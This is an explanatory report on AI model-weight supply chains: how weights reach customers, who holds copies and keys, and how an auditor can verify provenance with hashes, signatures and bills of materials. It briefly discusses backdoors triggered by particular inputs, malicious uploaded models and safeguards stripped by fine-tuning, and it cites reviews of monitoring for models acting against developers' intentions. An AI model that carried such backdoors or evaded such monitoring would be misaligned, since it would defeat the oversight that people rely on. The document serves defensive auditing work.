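# How AI model weights reach customers, and how that supply chain can be audited

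## How copies of model weights reach customers

The weights of an AI model are numbers set during training. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses them, they determine what the model does with any input. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, has billions of weights, which its developer stores in ordinary computer files. Anyone with the files and powerful enough hardware can run the model. Copying the files costs almost nothing, even though training a leading model is very expensive.

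Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi, under a licence. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private and sells the use of the model. In both cases, copies of the weights usually leave the developer's machines. A download site, a cloud company, a volunteer who compressed the files and a contractor who adapted them may all stand between the developer and the customer, and any of them can hold, alter or lose a copy. These holders and the transfers between them make up the supply chain of the weights.

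In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) define the supply chain more broadly, to include all the software that produces, transforms, stores and serves a model. They found 11,508 packages behind a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. They also explain that a competent person can work out what a script or configuration file does by reading it, but nobody can do that with a file of weights, whose effect depends on the training data, the course of the training and chance. A customer who has confirmed that a file arrived intact may therefore still not know how the model will behave.

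A hospital group might use two AI models. The first is an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters (here, a parameter is one weight), which the group downloads and fine-tunes on its own servers. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a smaller dataset, in this case the group's discharge letters. The second is a closed model that the group rents, which runs in sealed racks in its data centre. The two models reach the group by very different routes, and its ability to inspect them differs just as much.

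### What a model release contains

A model release is a folder of files. The weights take up most of the space and are often stored in a format named safetensors. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes the usual layout on the largest model hub, a website where developers publish models and customers download them. Publishers split a large model into several weight files, or shards, and add an index that maps each part of the model to its shard. A small file, config.json, records the details of the architecture needed to assemble the model from its weights, such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary.

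The next component is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a number, because the model works only on numbers. Models for conversation also need a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that language models continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not their developers trained them for chat. The template adds markers that show where one speaker stops and another starts. Anyone who edits the template can change what the model reads without changing the weights.

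Some releases also include program code, typically because the standard software does not yet support the model's architecture. This code runs on the customer's machine. Customers almost never get the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The hospital group therefore can't rebuild its model from the original data and compare the result with the weights it received.

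The size of the weight files follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits each, 70 billion parameters take 140 GB. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits each and slightly changes the model's behaviour, reduces this to 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger because they also hold scaling factors that convert the short numbers back into usable values. For example, one 16-bit factor for every 128 weights increases the 35 GB to about 36 GB.

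The other files in the folder are tiny compared with the weights. In Tourist99's *tinyllama*, a small repository on Hugging Face, the weight file takes 2.2 GB, as expected for 1.1 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The tokenizer takes 3.62 MB and config.json takes 731 bytes. An auditor who checks only the largest files would cover well over 99% of the bytes but miss several of the places where a change is easiest to make.

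A model's size also determines who can run it and how quickly a copy can be transferred out. The 4-bit version of the hospital's model fits in the memory of one 80 GB graphics processor, while the 16-bit version needs at least two. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the 4-bit version takes under five minutes to transfer and the 16-bit version takes about nineteen. Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). It would take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit version would be too large for most hospitals' servers to run, but it would fit on a portable drive.

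### Public download from a hub

The developer of an open-weight model opens an account on a hub, creates a repository and uploads the model files. Customers download them with a browser or, more often, with a line of code that names the repository. Each customer then has a full copy and can run it, alter it or pass it on as the licence allows. The hub can count downloads but can't track what anyone does with the model afterwards. The developer can replace the files in the repository, so the same name may later lead to different weights, but can't change or delete the copies that people have already downloaded.

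Many customers never download from the developer. Companies keep internal mirrors, and other users re-upload models under their own names. Tourist99's TinyLlama repository has one contributor and three commits, and nothing in its file list connects the account with the researchers who trained the model. Most re-uploads are probably harmless, and many are useful. For example, a hospital that wants a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits may find that the developer published only the 16-bit files and that a volunteer converted them.

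This secondary trade is large. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, puts the number of models derived from Qwen at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 more added each day. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that republishes other developers' models in quantised and ready-to-tune form. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) maps these derivations as family trees. A model's children may be fine-tuned versions, quantised versions, merges of several models, or adapters, which are small files of extra weights that work only with the base model they were trained for. Some trees span many generations. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads on Hugging Face went to models at least two rounds of derivation away from the original. For those downloads, at least two parties have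 handled the weights since the original developer released them, and the customer may know only the last party's name.

Hugging Face dominates this route. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models for 2025. By September 2026 it had 18 million users, including more than 200,000 companies, and 3 million public models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). A single publisher can store a great deal there. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit research institute, announced in August that its storage allotment was rising to nearly two petabytes, enough for about 14,000 copies of the hospital's model at 16 bits.

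Most downloads go to a small share of the available models. According to Hugging Face figures for the first seven months of 2026, reported by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Models with under a billion parameters took 83% of downloads where the size was known, and models above 100 billion took 1%. Many people therefore look at the popular repositories, which are also the most rewarding to attack. The hospital's auditor may be the first person to examine an obscure conversion of a 70-billion-parameter model carefully. An American publisher also does not guarantee an American origin, since most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters in that period were fine-tuned, quantised or otherwise converted versions of Chinese ones.

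On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced an agreement to buy the hub, Hugging Face, for $12.93 billion. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promised that the platform would stay open to every model builder and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. US Justice Department officials want to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. It would then own the main download site, to which it is also, by Huang's account, the largest contributor of models and data. The sale would not alter a file that the hospital has already downloaded, but an auditor who relies on the hub's records should know who was running the hub when it made them.

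### Delivery under a private licence

A developer can also send weights to named customers without publishing them. It delivers the files through a private repository, a cloud storage folder or an encrypted disk, and a contract specifies where the customer may run them, whether it may fine-tune them and who else may have access. The developer controls the keys until delivery. Once the customer has decrypted the files, they are as easy to copy as any others, and the developer relies mainly on the contract to control their use. This doesn't always prevent leaks. In January 2024, an employee of a customer of the French developer Mistral put a copy online.

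Integrators may also hold copies of the weights. If the hospital group hired a contractor to install a licensed model, the contractor would probably handle the decrypted files at some point and might keep a test copy or a backup. A count of authorised copies that covers only those held by the signatories would miss the contractor's copy.

### Fine-tuning inside a provider's service

Many customers want a model adapted to their work but don't want to manage weights. They upload a dataset to the developer or a cloud company, which trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer a model name to call over the network. The customer has no copy of the model, so can't move the model elsewhere or inspect its files. The same is true of a private instance. For example, Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* runs on a separate instance of ChatGPT within the laboratory's part of Microsoft's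 Azure cloud, which separates Sandia's questions from other people's but leaves the weights in the cloud.

The provider can also change the model offered under a given name. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, while customers had no public change log and no earlier version to return to. Providers now commonly offer dated versions, which helps, but customers still have to trust that a dated version stays the same. The contract limits who can see the prompts. Mozilla notes that closed vendors include zero data retention and compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, by default, which is convenient for a hospital.

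### Closed models in sealed racks

Until recently, a customer that wanted to use a leading closed model had to send its data off-site. On 2 December 2026, Amazon offered regulated industries the option of running Claude in their own data centres on equipment from its cloud division, AWS (*AWS and Anthropic extend partnership*, 2026). Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports the same for OpenAI's models. The customer provides floor space, power and cooling, while AWS installs and operates the chips, network and storage (Cornelißen, *Claude on-premises*, 2026).

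The weights are thus in the hospital's building, but the hospital cannot access them. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026) describes isolation hardware that should keep both AWS and the model's developer from reading prompts and outputs. Amazon cites this hardware as one reason Anthropic agreed to on-premises delivery.

### Hand delivery to classified networks

A classified network has no connection to the internet, so somebody has to carry the weights in. The best-documented case is Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* that it had agreed to work with Microsoft to deploy an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, a supercomputer at the lab. That May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights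 of the model o3, according to Keating's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026). OpenAI has not published o3's size, but the weights could plausibly fit in briefcases, since a trillion-parameter model takes 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, which one portable drive can hold.

On 28 August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado on a classified network, shared by researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Its listed uses include studying plutonium aging and safeguards against biological threats. According to Keating, Venado moved to the secure network in August, after a period of general scientific work. If so, the weights spent about three months on Venado under looser conditions, and a custody record that began with the classified network would omit that time.

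Public accounts don't say who held the keys to the briefcases, whether the files inside were encrypted, or what became of the drives. The laboratory runs the machine, so it controls how the model is used. OpenAI presumably can't monitor that use or update the model remotely, and a new version would require another delivery.

### Who holds what on each route

The entries below describe the usual arrangement. Where a contract can shift the answer, the auditor needs the contract.

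| Route | Who holds a copy | Who holds the keys | Who can change the model | Who can see its use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public download from a hub | The developer, the hub, its mirrors and everyone who downloads | No key protects the files; the publisher's account credentials control the repository | The publisher changes the repository; each holder changes its own copy | The customer alone, if it runs the model on its own machines |
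| Private licence | The developer, the customer and any contractor it lets in | The developer until delivery, then the customer too | The customer, within the contract; the developer by sending a new version | The customer |
| Fine-tuning inside a provider's service | The developer and any cloud company that hosts the model | The developer or the cloud company | The provider; the customer only through the data and settings it submits | The customer and, within the contract's limits, the provider |
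| Sealed racks on the customer's premises | The developer, and the racks in the customer's building | The suppliers; the contract should show which of them | The cloud company and the developer | The customer; the hardware should shut out both suppliers |
| Hand delivery to a classified network | The developer and the government operator | Not public in the Los Alamos case | The operator, on its own machine; the developer by bringing a new version | The operator |

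### Why customers want the weights nearby

The obvious reason for a hospital to run a model on site is that patient data never has to leave the building. Business Quarter likewise gives the motive for AWS's offer as data residency, meaning rules on where an organisation may process its data. Cost may matter even more. In a conference interview reported in *Model plane shifts on-prem as agentic AI favors owning compute* (Knight, 2026), Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of the server maker Oxide, puts economics first and the location of models a close second. Cantrill sells servers to companies that want to own them, so his ranking deserves some caution, but the reasoning is sound for a customer that keeps its machines busy. A customer with its own copy of the weights can also keep using a version it has tested, which is very useful in a clinic.

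However, running a model takes work. In a survey for Mozilla, 79% of developers used open models and 71% closed ones, and half used both, as the hospital group does. But open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Respondents named computing costs (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%), and maintenance (24%) as obstacles to running open models. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so its findings about their drawbacks are more credible.

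Open models also lag behind closed ones in quality. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers of closed models may have reached those scores earlier with unreleased models. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index and finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

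The lag of three or four months, which would hardly matter to most hospitals, applies to the largest open models. The hospital group has chosen a model with 70 billion parameters, so Mozilla's comparison by hardware is closer to its situation. In September 2026, the best open model that fitted on one server scored ten index points below the overall leader, and the best that fitted on a single graphics processor scored twenty-three below. The gap is wider for long documents. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. A hospital could reasonably use the small open model for letters and rent the closed one for long patient histories, but it would then have two supply chains to audit.

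### What can go wrong

An intruder or an insider can steal closed weights from the developer, a cloud company or a customer, and run the model outside the developer's controls. Someone with access to a repository, a mirror or a disk in transit can tamper with the files. In February 2024, researchers disclosed about a hundred models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them. A publisher can give a false origin, by mistake or to escape a licence, and the customer inherits duties and defects it doesn't know about. Anyone who trained the model along the way could have planted a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests tend to miss it. Fine-tuning or conversion can remove safeguards, such as the trained refusal to help with dangerous requests, even unintentionally. A developer that discovers a serious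 fault after publication can delete its repository but cannot recall the copies on other people's disks.

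## Deciding what the audit has to establish

A hospital board that has heard about tampered files and planted behaviour will probably ask its auditor, "Is our model safe to use?" The auditor can't answer that question as it stands, because "safe" might refer to the accuracy of the discharge letters, the privacy of patients, the integrity of the files or the group's legal position. An audit of the supply chain can establish where the weights came from, who has handled them and whether the model running today is the one the group approved. Clinical testing is needed to find out whether the letters are medically accurate, but the results are of little use if the group later runs different weights.

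### From a request to claims

An auditor can check a claim if it names a particular object, a property of that object and a date, and if the auditor knows in advance what observation would refute it. "These are the developer's files" lacks only the date and the specific files and release. With those added, the claim becomes "On 1 December, the weight files on the group's internal mirror were identical to the files the developer released as version 1.0." To check it, the auditor computes a hash of each file, a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes, and compares it with the value in the developer's signed list. Any mismatch refutes the claim.

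"No unencrypted copy exists outside the racks" needs more work. Read literally, it is almost certainly false, because the developer runs the same model for other customers and needs a usable copy to do so. The group presumably means the copy in its own building. Even then the auditor would be trying to prove a negative, and a clean search of every disk within reach leaves out the disks beyond it. It is better to replace the claim with several narrower ones:

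- The developer encrypted the files before sending them.
- The developer released the key only to chips that had proved which hardware and software they were running.
- Nobody can export the key or the decrypted weights from those chips.

The auditor can look for evidence on each of these. Anything the evidence doesn't settle, such as a possible undiscovered flaw in the chips, belongs in the report as an assumption.

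Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. This objection has little force against claims about files, since comparing hashes is a settled method that any competent person can repeat. But it applies almost fully to the claim that nobody planted a backdoor in the weights. On that question, an honest report would say that the auditor ran certain tests for a certain time and found no trigger.

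### Who commissions the audit

The party that commissions an audit usually chooses the claims, and the auditor can normally inspect only what that party controls or has a contractual right to see. The hospital group can open its own servers to an auditor, but it can't make the cloud company hand over the maintenance logs for the sealed racks unless their contract requires it. Such a clause is much easier to get before signing than after.

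A developer worries most about theft of its weights and wants one report it can show to every customer. It tends to favour broad claims about its own processes and has little reason to pay for a close look at one hospital's servers. A regulator wants comparable evidence from many firms and may have the legal power to demand it. An insurer wants to estimate the chance and size of a loss, so it cares a lot about faults that many clients share. If 500 insured hospitals run the same republished model, one backdoor could lead to 500 claims at once. The insurer can't compel access, but it can refuse to cover a client that doesn't grant it.

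These parties may also disagree about who should see the results. A hospital that finds an altered file would probably want to fix it quietly, while its insurer would want to be told the same day. Other hospitals with the same file would benefit from a public warning. The parties should settle this in the engagement letter, before the auditor finds anything.

### The two chains

The next step is to write down every holder of the weights, every transfer between holders and every change to the files. For the letters model, suppose the group's records and its engineers' recollections give this chain:

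1. The developer trains the 70-billion-parameter model and publishes the 16-bit weights on a hub.
2. A community account copies the repository, replaces the chat template and republishes the folder under its own name.
3. The group's engineers download the republished folder to an internal mirror.
4. They copy it to a training server and train an adapter on discharge letters.
5. They merge the adapter into the weights, which produces a new 16-bit model.
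6. They convert the merged model to 4 bits.
7. They copy the 4-bit model to two production servers, and a backup system copies all of these machines every night.

The rented model has a shorter chain, and the group can observe less of it. A plausible version, which the auditor would have to confirm from the contract and the suppliers, is:

1. The developer trains the model and keeps the master copy.
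2. It prepares a version for the chips in the racks, perhaps with fewer bits per weight, and encrypts it.
3. The cloud company delivers the encrypted files to the racks, over a network or on a disk.
4. The chips obtain the key and decrypt the weights in memory.
5. The cloud company's technicians maintain the racks and replace failed drives, and the developer sends new versions from time to time.

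Such a list largely determines what the auditor has to establish. For each transfer, the auditor has to establish that the files received are the same as the files sent. For each change, the auditor has to establish that the output came only from the stated input and process. For each holder, the auditor has to establish which copies it kept. This third task is easy to underestimate. In the letters chain, one download has become at least five sets of weights inside the hospital: the mirror's copy, the training server's copy, the merged model and two 4-bit copies. Together they take up about 490 GB, not counting backups.

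Drawing the supply chain before testing starts can show, for example, that a stranger has edited the template file in what the board believes is "the developer's model". The edit may well be an improvement, and the weights may be untouched, but the claim "these are the developer's files" is false for the folder as a whole. The auditor should split that claim into one about the weights and another about the template.

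### A bill of materials for the letters model

A bill of materials puts this information in a form software can read. The term comes from manufacturing, where it means a list of the parts in a product. A short one for the letters model might contain the entries below.

| Entry | What the bill records | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights, 16-bit | Name, version, developer, licence, hash of each file | That the developer released files with these hashes |
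| Chat template | Name of the community account, hash | What the template does |
| Discharge letters, 2023–2025 | Owner, date range, hash of the dataset, no text | That the training run used these letters and no others |
| Letters adapter | Hash, base model, training settings | That training on the letters produced it |
| Production model, 4-bit | Hash, parent models, conversion tool | That it came from those parents, and how it behaves |
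| Serving software | Package names and versions | That the production servers run those versions |

According to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), the three dominant formats for software bills of materials are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation; CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP; and SWID Tags. SPDX and CycloneDX have begun to cover AI models. CycloneDX now lists a model as a component with a name, version and licence, and the entry can include a model card describing the model's training data, intended use, test results and limitations. SPDX 3.0 has fields for AI systems, including some for compliance with rules such as the EU's AI Act. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption as limited because few people know of these bills, the tools are immature and keeping a bill up to date by hand takes a lot of work.

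The entry for the discharge letters contains a hash because the group can't put patient records in a document it gives to suppliers. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends this approach, which binds the bill to a dataset without exposing the data. If the group shows an auditor a dataset two years later, the auditor can confirm that it is the one in the bill. The hash doesn't establish that the engineers trained on that dataset. The group would need records made during training to establish that, such as the signed ones the AIBoMGen tool produces.

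A bill of materials generated from a model's public page is usually too incomplete to be useful to a customer. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, ran an OWASP tool on 97,940 models that each had more than 100 downloads. The tool scores each bill out of 100 by adding up the weighted share of fields present in each of five categories, then subtracting a penalty for missing important fields. The average score was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7. Every bill had all the required fields, but these include items such as a serial number, which don't describe the model. On average, bills had only 19.5% of the model-card fields. About 73% included a licence, and 39% listed at least one dataset.

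Even a perfect score would be weak evidence, because the tool checks only whether a field is present, not whether it is true. A bill can name the wrong base model without losing points. Erfan and colleagues also left out models with few downloads, which probably have worse documentation and include many of the obscure conversions that most interest an auditor. The bill is still useful because each entry is a specific claim that the auditor can try to refute.

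### How much confidence to aim for

Two audits of the same claim can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on what the auditors saw and for how long. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. The costs below are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Typical duration | Access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Cost |
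|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Queries to several versions of the model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | A partial view of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
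| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models including their weights, any system or decision, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything in AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, inspection of hardware, unannounced visits and several separate audit teams | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat, compromised hardware or an unknown flaw in the cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

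At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that it followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor can say that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size, and an AAL-4 auditor can say so even if the company was trying to hide one. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment.

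The levels are defined for a single company that holds all the evidence, so they only partly fit a chain of several firms. The group has complete access to the letters model's weights, which an auditor of a frontier developer would get only at AAL-3. However, it knows almost nothing about how the developer trained them, and may never learn the name of the person behind the community account. For the sealed racks, the group can question two large companies that have policies and records, but it can't examine the weights. A single level for either chain would hide these differences, so it is more informative to give a level for each claim and to write "not verified" where nobody has looked.

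A conclusion about the whole chain is also weaker than the conclusions about its parts. Suppose that an auditor is 95% confident in each of five claims, and that the overall conclusion needs all five to be true. If the possible errors are independent of each other, then:

confidence in the whole chain = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If the errors are related, the figure could be from 0.75 to 0.95. Auditors can rarely put precise numbers on such claims, but a board that reads five reassuring findings should remember that it needs all five to be true.

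A good audit of the developer might not cover the racks. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-known product and misses a riskier one. One of their examples is custom weights that the developer has moved to a data centre a customer controls. An AAL-2 report on the developer's public service would therefore provide little information about the copy in the hospital. They also want an audit's conclusion to lapse when the model version, the safety settings or the method of deployment changes, so each new version sent to the racks should prompt at least a partial recheck.

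Few hospitals would pay $300,000 to audit one model, and most of the useful checks on the letters chain cost far less. The AAL-2 practice most worth copying is basing conclusions on direct evidence instead of the company's statements. The group can gather that evidence on its own servers in a few days.

### Control lists an auditor could use today

An auditor can take some checks from existing lists of controls. At least three organisations have published lists that deal with weights, each for a different audience.

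The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) comes closest to describing the chain as a customer would see it. The coalition, an industry group, asks developers to sign checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), verify each one before using it in the next stage, document the origin of any earlier model they built on, and keep a manifest of their data sources with hashes. It gives sound reasons, including that an insider with access to storage could alter weights and compromise every application that uses them. The guide describes what should exist but not how an auditor can test for it.

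The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) set out steps for auditors to follow for each control. Under the most relevant control, on secure development, the auditor obtains an inventory of models, compares it with the logs of training jobs, and examines a sample. The auditor must then verify that weights are "signed, version-controlled, and validated prior to deployment". The comparison is a real test because it could reveal a model missing from the inventory.

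In many of the other steps, the auditor accepts documents as evidence that a policy exists, that an executive has approved it and that staff have been trained. For independent assessment, the Cloud Security Alliance has the auditor collect reports such as SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's controls, or certificates under the security standard ISO 27001. These help show that a company is well run, but a SOC 2 report on a cloud company would probably not mention the particular disk a technician removed from the hospital's racks last month.

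RAND, a research organisation, lists 19 controls on model weights and the threats each one addresses. Most aim to prevent theft, for example by encrypting the weights, restricting access, separating networks, and putting guards and badge readers on doors. Two concern integrity, and one of these specifies hashes and digital signatures for checking it. None deals with which earlier model the weights came from. That makes sense for a developer protecting its own work, but a customer who downloads a republished model needs this information. RAND also gives no test procedures. One of its controls, regular backups, creates more copies, so an auditor who confirms that it is in place should add those copies to the list of who holds the weights.

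An auditor can easily turn most of these items into tests. For example, to check the requirement for signed and validated weights on paper, the auditor reads the hospital's policy of loading only approved files. To test it, the auditor copies the 4-bit model from a production server, computes the hashes and compares them with the approved list. The auditor then changes one byte in a spare copy and tries to load it. If the server accepts the altered file, the hospital is not enforcing its policy.

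### Access and independence

Reviews of AI developers offer good evidence on how much access matters. In August 2026, Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the part about models that act against their developers' intentions. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

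Anthropic had the right to veto that October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR had much deeper access in November for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reviewers could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that rival developers could use the confidential details to move faster. Readers could therefore check less of what the reviewers knew than they could in October. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

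METR was judging how models behave, which is harder than auditing the custody of files, but its terms of engagement would suit the hospital's audit well. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The group should ask for the same right over its report on the racks. The report should also give the exact version of everything the auditor examined, as METR (2026) did in March when it reviewed two dated versions of an earlier Anthropic report. METR also committed to publishing an updated review if later changes materially affected its opinions.

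Access doesn't make an auditor independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces that the company has begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly answers no. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant in that position would probably have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

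Revocable access is the more serious problem, and a contract can partly address it by fixing the auditor's rights for a set period. How much the personal ties matter depends on the claim. A biased auditor who lied about a comparison of hashes would risk exposure, because anyone with the files can repeat it. But outsiders cannot repeat an interview with the cloud company's technicians, so the reader has to rely on the auditor's judgement.

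Brundage and colleagues recommend that individual auditors have no direct financial stake in the company, that audit firms not depend on any one client for much of their revenue, and that payment not depend on the result. They concede that an auditor may still fear losing future work. In the hospital's case, the most likely conflict is that the audit firm earns far more from the cloud company than from the hospital. They also advise auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. For example, if the cloud company won't show its records of removed drives, the auditor shouldn't simply accept its assurance that it destroyed the drives.

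Suppliers have a fair reason to limit access, since an auditor can leak weights too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts to identify seven kinds of risk that outside evaluators bring, including theft of the model, tampering, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists after the work ends. It rates the severity of each risk for six kinds of access, ranging from simple queries to access to the model's internals and the computers it runs on. Google supported the project and developers' staff took part, which may explain why developers' concerns feature heavily. Still, the main principle is sensible: evaluators should get the least access that will answer the question, for a limited time.

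For the sealed racks, that may mean no access to the weights. An auditor who wants to know where the developer sent the key needs the record of key releases and the chips' signed reports on their own state; a copy of the model would not help. Hurel and colleagues considered only closed models, whereas the letters model has public base weights. Its fine-tuned weights, however, may have memorised passages from real discharge letters, so an auditor's copy could expose patients' information. The auditor should work on the group's own machines with an account that expires, because anyone who takes a copy away becomes another holder in the supply chain.

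## Checking that the files are the ones the developer released

The claim that the base model's files are the ones the developer released is among the easiest to test in the hospital group's audit, because the copy on the internal mirror either matches the release or doesn't. The auditor needs the hash of each file, a manifest listing the developer's hashes, and a signature showing that the manifest came from the developer.

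### Hashes, manifests and signatures

SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, written as 64 letters and digits. An accidental change to a file has about one chance in 2²⁵⁶ (roughly 10⁷⁷) of leaving the hash unchanged, and nobody has published a practical way to alter a file deliberately and keep the same hash. A server that hashes one gigabyte per second takes under two and a half minutes to hash the 140 GB base model.

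A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not who made them. If the group copied the expected hash from the page that offered the file, anyone who could edit that page could have replaced both the file and the hash. A signature from the developer protects against this.

Signing the manifest, which covers the release as a whole, is safer than signing each file separately. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users could mix separately signed files from different releases. New weights with an old tokenizer would then pass every check, even though the developer never tested the two together. To sign the manifest, the developer's software uses it and a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature of about 70 bytes, even for a 140 GB release. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private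 key signed exactly this manifest.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) introduced a common format for signing models. One signature covers the whole release, including the weights, configuration files and tokenizer (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

The signing program hashes each file in the model folder and lists every file path with its hash. It can split very large files and hash the pieces in parallel. It then puts the list into a statement in the format of in-toto, an open-source project for signed claims about software, and signs the statement. The program doesn't change the model files. It saves the list, the signature and the material needed to check them in one small file beside the model, usually named model.sig.

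A developer can sign with an ordinary private key or a company certificate, but must then guard the key for years, because a thief could use it to sign as the developer. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure, which works roughly as follows:

1. The developer's release system logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and receives a token that confirms its account.
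2. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links a new public key to the account. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
3. The release system signs the manifest and discards the private key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log, and the developer publishes proof of the entry with the model.

To check the signature, the customer has to state which account and which identity provider it expects. This matters because anyone with an account can get a valid certificate for it, so an attacker can validly sign a harmful model under the attacker's own name.

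The log is append-only, so nobody should be able to remove an entry without detection. It arranges its entries in a tree of hashes, so proving that one entry is present takes only about log₂ N hashes in a log of N entries, or about 30 for a billion entries.

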